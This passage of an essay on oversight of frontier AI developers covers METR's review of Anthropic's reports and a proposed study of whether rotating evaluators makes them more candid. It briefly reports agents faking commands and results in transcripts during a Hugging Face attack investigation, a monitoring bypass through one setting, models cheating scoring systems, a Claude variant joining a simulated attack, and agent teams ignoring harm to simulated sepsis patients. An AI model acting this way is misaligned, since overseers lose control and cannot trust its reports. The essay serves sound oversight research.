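METR then made its own estimate. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, most of its staff there concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence is a combined score on many benchmarks, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models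 About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR added other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise.

The benchmark figures alone therefore could not settle whether Anthropic was above or below two. METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers that the redactions existed and which conclusions rested on the redacted material. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration shows clearly only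 when the unreleased models are included.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the first week of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably already crossed it.

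Anthropic must have expected METR to review its August report, because METR had already reviewed three of its earlier reports and METR staff began work at the company two days before the August one came out. The version that METR could read was also more candid than the public one. Expecting a critical reader may help explain that, but companies also ordinarily write more freely in documents that competitors won't see. The prospect of METR's visit did not stop Anthropic from giving the public the less informative sentence.

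### Other corrections

The February report made a plainer error about the survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it had contacted again never answered the question directly. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, and the report had counted the remaining person as a no. METR (2026) considered this a significant fault in the evidence but still accepted the conclusion, largely because the model had by then been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of research.

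The missing answer came to light when METR asked for the evidence behind the claim and Anthropic supplied the details. METR's account of this review begins on 6 March, after the report had come out, and mentions no earlier agreement to check the section. Anthropic's staff knew that METR read their work, since METR was already examining a separate report on sabotage by the same model, in versions dated 11 February and 3 March (METR, 2026). They had also disclosed the five original answers in the Opus 4.6 system card, where a careful reader could have noticed the change from five to none, so deliberate concealment is unlikely.

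In the 2025 pilot, METR reviewed Anthropic's report before publication and asked the company to confirm several assumptions. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Monitoring systems check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and they stop being useful if training has taught the model to leave such thoughts out. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later described the issue publicly in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which also covered Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

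The staff involved knew METR would read the wrong answer, because it was a reply to METR. If they had known it was wrong, fear of discovery should have stopped them from giving it, so it was probably an honest mistake that nobody had checked until METR's question prompted them to. METR also tried to back-check the company's official answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency. The employees came partly from an open call for volunteers, a method that would not catch a company set on misleading its reviewer.

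In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. They relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than it would like to help simulated users with harmful requests, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, about as well behaved as its own models or better. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

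These were new tests, and neither company reviewed the other's transcripts or set out to correct a particular claim. The companies had released these models before the exercise, so the people who first tested them probably did not know that a competitor would later test them too. Both companies agreed to the exercise. Like a rival audit firm, neither had colleagues to protect, but publishing on the same day gave both a reason to be polite.

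In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic corrected its own record. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on its contractors' chats with the models, 133 million of them according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. When it disclosed the gap, it also revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

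METR had looked at the February Risk Report while the filters were still off, but only at the section on automated research. It left out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons because it lacked the expertise.

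## Whether a scheduled handover would discipline AI evaluators

The errors in Anthropic's reports came out because an outsider asked for evidence or because the company looked again. Nobody in those cases faced a scheduled handover to a successor, and no study seems to have tested whether one would make AI evaluators more candid.

### The proposal to rotate evaluators

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) seem to have made the only explicit proposal to rotate AI evaluators, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They want developers to let outside evaluators work on site continuously, with about as much access as the developers' own safety staff. Among other terms, they suggest that evaluators rotate between reviews, and they point to similar rules in nuclear power, bank supervision and auditing.

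Charnock and colleagues favour rotating evaluators because one who keeps returning to the same company may come to see things as its staff do, or may soften findings in the hope of more work. They acknowledge that a newcomer has to learn each developer's systems and that there may be too few evaluators to rotate. In that case, they would have people from the evaluator's organisation who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings.

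They do not argue that an evaluator would report more because a successor will read the file. They come closest when they discuss unannounced inspections, which could encourage a developer to keep up good practices all year, but that threat disciplines the developer and not the evaluator. The case for anticipated discovery among AI evaluators is therefore an argument by analogy, mainly with the loan officers in Argentina.

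### How well the analogy fits

Suppose an evaluator reported in the spring that a developer's monitoring system checks everything its AI agents do inside the company. In the autumn, the evaluator learns that the system has never checked subagents, which are agents that other agents launch to do part of a job. (This evaluator is invented, but METR found a gap of this kind at Anthropic in March 2026.) The evaluator can correct the spring report or say nothing.

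Correcting it would suggest that the evaluator's spring work was careless, just as a downgrade suggested that a loan officer had lent badly. It would also embarrass the developer. The Argentine bank wanted to know about its bad loans, but an AI company may not want customers to know about its monitoring. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares evaluators who depend on such income with the credit-rating agencies that bond issuers paid before the 2008 crisis. An evaluator may therefore have more to lose by admitting a mistake than a loan officer did, and so more reason to stay silent.

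Nobody has yet scheduled a handover between AI evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive has promised its embedded evaluators "ongoing access". From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their published safety plans. In the version that one chamber sent to the other, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, but does not limit how many years the same auditor may return. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. These rules set dates for reviews, and a contract could easily add a date for changing the reviewer. The Argentine loan officers' ratings began to lose their value after about a year and a half, so a one-year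 term would end before that point, though evaluators' reports may lose value faster or slower.

The record an evaluator leaves is more detailed than a loan file, but it can be incomplete or false. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Agents had also learned to fake the commands and results in the transcripts, and the investigators found these techniques in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

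Getting a different result when a test is rerun may not show that the first evaluator was wrong. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the same input can produce different outputs because of the model's version, its settings or chance. Suppose a model can do a dangerous task half the time. An evaluator who makes ten attempts will see three successes or fewer about 17% of the time, so if the evaluator reports three and a successor sees six, the successor has not shown that anyone hid anything. With 100 attempts, the chance of 30 successes or fewer is about 1 in 25,000, so if the evaluator reports 30 and a successor finds a rate of 50%, the successor has good reason to ask what happened. More attempts therefore make a record easier to check as well as more accurate.

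A successor also needs to know what the evaluator knew and when. The Illinois text lets a developer restrict the auditor's note-taking and stop the auditor from copying, keeping or removing materials, so an auditor could leave with only the finished report. By contrast, California's law on AI auditors requires them to keep the documents that support a result for at least ten years and to sign and date a statement that the audit is complete, according to the bill text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

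The successor's freedom to report is the weakest part of the analogy. A successor from the same organisation embarrasses their own employer by exposing a predecessor. A successor from a rival organisation avoids this problem but still needs the developer's permission for access. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses, which would let a developer block publication of the findings. Illinois gives officials a redacted copy of each audit report, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report.

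Whether exposure would hurt an evaluator more than an admission depends on who hears about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments. If so, an evaluator whose successor finds the subagent gap in old logs could lose a great deal. But a developer choosing its next evaluator might not mind an omission that made it look safe, just as a polluting plant in Gujarat might have preferred an auditor with a record of false readings. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report, which should help because other clients and colleagues can then judge that person by the work. Nobody seems to have measured how much exposure has hurt any AI evaluator.

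The developer's own testers are in some ways more like the loan officers. They have the same employer before and after a handover, their successors can read everything, and the managers who hear bad news also decide promotions. But those managers may want to release the model, so a handover would work best if the testers and their successors reported to someone who does not gain from a release.

### How often a successor must succeed

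By the rule from the loan officer model, an evaluator has reason to own up to a problem only if the chance of detection exceeds the penalty for owning up divided by the penalty for exposure. The successor must therefore find and report more than one hidden problem in four if the penalty for exposure is four times as large, and more than one in two if it is twice as large. The multiple that Hertzberg and colleagues found in Argentina may not hold for AI evaluators.

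The detection chance for the subagent gap is the product of the chances that the successor can read the logs, examines the relevant part, recognises the gap, and reports it to people whose opinion matters to the first evaluator. The figures in the table are invented.

| Successor | Can read the logs | Examines that part | Recognises the gap | Reports it | Detection chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
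| Colleague in the same organisation | 100% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 28% |
| Outsider with limited access | 50% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 18% |
| Outsider with guaranteed access and more time | 100% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 50% |

If exposure is four times as bad for the evaluator as owning up, either the colleague or the outsider with guaranteed access is enough to make the evaluator speak, but the outsider with limited access is not. If it is only twice as bad, even the outsider with guaranteed access only just reaches the threshold. Every figure in a row has to be fairly high, because a successor who is prevented from doing one of the four things won't catch anyone, even if they are good at the other three.

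The developer's power can also raise the threshold. Suppose an evaluator loses 5 points of reputation by admitting a problem and 20 if the problem is exposed, so the threshold is 25%. If the developer also drops evaluators who report bad news, and losing the contract is equivalent to losing another 10 points, the loss from admitting rises to 15 and the threshold to 75%. If the developer would drop an exposed evaluator too, the loss from exposure rises to 30 and the threshold is 50%. Protecting the contracts of evaluators who report problems may therefore encourage admissions as much as improving the successor's access would.

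### Short-lived models and scarce evaluators

One objection is that AI models do not last as long as loans. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026), a forum post, reports that releases are weeks apart and that outside evaluators usually get days to test a model. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested. By the time a successor evaluator takes over, the developer may have replaced the model, and nobody may care what the first evaluator missed in the old one.

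This makes the successor's job harder and, worse, gives the evaluator a reason to wait. An evaluator can stay silent in the hope that the company will retire the model, as the loan officer does in the hope that the borrower will recover. If there is a 60% chance that the company retires the model before the successor reads the file, a 50% chance of detection falls to 20%.

One reply is to hand over responsibility for a company's systems instead of for a model. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators examine how a developer monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do and how it trains them. These arrangements change too, and they warn that findings about monitoring go out of date quickly. But a successor with dated logs can still check whether a report from the spring was true at the time, for example by establishing that the monitoring system missed subagents then,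 even if it has since started checking them. For claims about a particular model, the successor would have to read the file within weeks of the first report, which makes the arrangement closer to a back-check than to a rotation.

There are also few people who could take turns as evaluators. When Illinois passed its law, an opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) raised the question of who would perform the audits, since auditors must have experience working with experts in the safety of the most advanced models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, many such experts own shares in AI companies. In a small field, the successor may be a friend or former colleague of the outgoing evaluator, who may in turn take over the successor's files the next year. Most successors of the Chinese audit partners had signed reports with the partner they replaced, and audits improved less after those handovers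 than after others.

Rotating individuals instead of whole organisations would need fewer people. Suppose six evaluators work inside a developer. If two of them changed places with colleagues elsewhere every four months, each would serve for a year, and four people who knew the systems would remain at every change. But those four would have helped to write the old reports. At US audit firms, restatements increased most when a new lead partner arrived with other newcomers, so the people who stay may slow the discovery of old mistakes. A bigger organisation could have people from outside the team read the departing members' files.

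Random handovers would need fewer staff, but they would lower a detection chance that is already low. If they happened half the time, even the outsider with guaranteed access would barely be enough to make the evaluator report bad news when the penalty for exposure is four times the penalty for owning up.

### Access, careers and honest mistakes

A developer that controls access could admit a friendly successor or withhold the first evaluator's notes from the next one. The first evaluator's agreement with the developer should therefore give the next evaluator the right to read those notes, which need not leave the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could protect trade secrets by holding evaluators' notes in escrow, with a third party who releases them only on agreed terms. This would also preserve the notes for a successor, provided that the developer could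 not edit them.

Someone other than the developer should also choose the successor, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they assigned auditors to plants at random. California has passed a framework for licensing independent verification organisations, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it does not require any developer to use one. Leicht, in *Send Them In*, wants the US government to strengthen outside evaluators and secure their access to the leading companies. A government that guaranteed access could attach a condition about handovers. Without such a guarantee, a developer can decline the arrangement.

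Evaluators also change employers, which the Argentine officers hardly ever did. An evaluator who leaves the field has little to lose from a successor's finding. Others may join a company they have evaluated, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns. The prospect of such a job gives them a reason to be lenient, and a developer that later hires them might forgive an omission that worked in its favour.

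A cooling-off period would help with this if it lasted longer than the successor's first review. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they have supervised. If the same rule applied to AI evaluators and the successor reported within six months, the developer and other employers would see the findings before the developer could hire the predecessor. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would make recruitment harder, and it wouldn't affect evaluators who leave for unrelated jobs.

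The last objection is that most errors in evaluations may not involve concealment. The miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report and its first reply about training pressure on the chain of thought both look like honest mistakes. Fear of discovery cannot make evaluators report a subagent gap they don't know about or a weekly warning they have got used to, so only a fresh look helps with these errors.

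In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring. Besides the subagent gap, the employee found that changing a single setting made the system treat agents' activity as coming from a different program, so the activity escaped monitoring. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. The employee's fresh look was valuable, but only after they had learned how the system worked. Evaluators who rotate every few weeks may leave just as they become useful, so an organisation that mainly fears honest mistakes might prefer to add newcomers without removing anyone.

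### When the evaluator is an AI agent

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research delegated much of the analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to AI agents. This cost about $400,000, and the agents were often unreliable. An agent has no salary or promotion to protect, and may not remember the work once its task ends. It may therefore lack the career concerns that usually lead people to report problems before a successor finds them.

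In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when several agents share responsibility. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but they could not meet both. Sometimes a single agent did the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight others, all running on the same Claude model.

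Teams usually put less weight on safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A single agent's evaluation results are therefore weak evidence of how a team of the same agents will behave.

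Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams were less likely to do each of these, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's. The table gives the extra share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team. The last column adjusts for those three behaviours.

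| Arrangement | Extra cases caught | After adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 3 |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both the safety lead and the specification | 32 | 12 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappeared after the adjustment, which fits the idea that responsibility had become diffuse. The written specification seems instead to have made the agents more cautious. The link was weaker in the news task, and the experiments covered only Claude models.

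Some teams also had reviewers. Each agent had to submit its part of the program to another agent, which could approve it or ask for changes, and some reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. Although the agents were building programs rather than evaluating them, and the reviewers sent work back instead of exposing anyone, knowing that somebody would read their work was not enough. Having a successor might even make things worse by giving an agent a reason to leave a problem for the next one.

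Naming a single responsible agent with authority over everyone's work is closer to what helped. An AI evaluator's task could include looking for problems in earlier evaluations, and a human could sign the result. The human, unlike the agent, has a career, and a successor could ask why they accepted the agent's conclusion. The answer may be hard to check, though. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that the UK's audit regulator found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality.

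It also proposes grading audits by several kinds of independence, including whether the testers share the substrate of the system under audit. For an AI evaluator, the substrate would presumably include the underlying model. An agent that takes over a file from another copy of the same model may miss the same problems, so its chance of detecting them could be low even with full access, and a different model would be a better successor.

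Models may still respond to the expectation of a check. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. That doesn't mean the model became more honest when it expected a check, because a model rewarded in training for high scores may write whatever it expects the successor to approve.

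### A trial

A trial would need to give reviewers a reason to stay silent about a problem. Each reviewer could first rate an AI model after reading transcripts that lead most people to call it safe. Two weeks later, they would get more transcripts, including one in which the organisers had planted a problem. It might show that the model had found the answers to a test before the runs that the reviewer had counted as honest passes. Reporting this would mean admitting that the first rating was wrong.

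The reviewers would receive a flat fee. To give them career concerns, the organisers could send an assessment of each reviewer's ability to organisations that hire evaluators, with the reviewers' consent. They would then assign reviewers at random to one of three groups:

- **No successor.** Reviewers submit a final report and hear nothing about a handover.
- **Handover.** Reviewers learn at the start that a named person will re-read their files on a stated date and report to the same organisations. The successor then does so.
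- **Cancelled handover.** Reviewers get the same announcement, but the organisers cancel the handover on the day, after the final reports are in.

To avoid deceiving anyone, the announcement in both groups should mention that the organisers may cancel.

If anticipated discovery works, both groups with an announced successor should report more seeded problems than the first group, before any successor has opened a file. The successors should also re-read the first group's files without warning, and any problems they add would measure the effect of a fresh reader. Reviewers whose handover was cancelled could keep their files for another round, knowing that no successor was coming. If they became less candid again, as the Argentine officers seem to have done after the deadline passed, the threat of a successor had probably made them report problems earlier.

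Suppose 60% of reviewers with no successor report the seeded problem, and the organisers want to detect a rise to 80%. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of reviewers in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.4,

or about 80. Three groups need 240 people. The two announced groups are identical until the final reports are in, so the organisers can combine them for the main comparison, which raises the chance of detecting the effect to about 88%. A smaller rise, from 60% to 70%, would need about 350 reviewers per group.

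Even 240 qualified AI evaluators would be hard to find. Giving each reviewer several files would reduce the number needed, but one person's decisions tend to be similar, which limits the reduction. With four seeded files per reviewer and a correlation of 0.3 between decisions, each reviewer would provide as much information as about 2.1 independent reviewers with one file each. The trial would then need about 38 reviewers per group, or 114 in all, not many more than the 98 auditors in Winn's experiment. However, reviewers who find four planted faults may guess that they are in a test. Security testers and research students could take part in a first version, but they may care less about their reputation among AI evaluators.

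Developers already have material for the planted faults. Charnock and colleagues report that, in a test, Anthropic's training monitors reliably caught about 90% of known cases in which a model had cheated its scoring system. Anthropic has also studied a version of Claude that sought high scores and readily joined a simulated attack on Hugging Face, though the company's automated tests did not detect that it was severely misaligned. Reviewers could examine transcripts from models like these.

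The organisers would need to record which transcripts each reviewer opened and for how long. These records would help separate reviewers who missed the problem because they never opened the crucial transcript from those who read it twice, left the problem out and so probably hid it. Including files with no planted fault would show whether announcing a handover makes reviewers raise more alarms in general. The organisers would also need to compare the hours reviewers work, because expecting a successor could make them less thorough as well as more candid. Departing partners in Winn's experiment planned less work on a client they were about to lose.

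Some of the planted problems should be matters of judgement, such as a model whose answers seem evasive but are not false. A successor could not prove that the first reviewer had noticed this. If an announced handover raised reporting of the cheating but not of the evasiveness, evaluators would be behaving like the crop lenders in India, who took care over the one fact that a successor could check.
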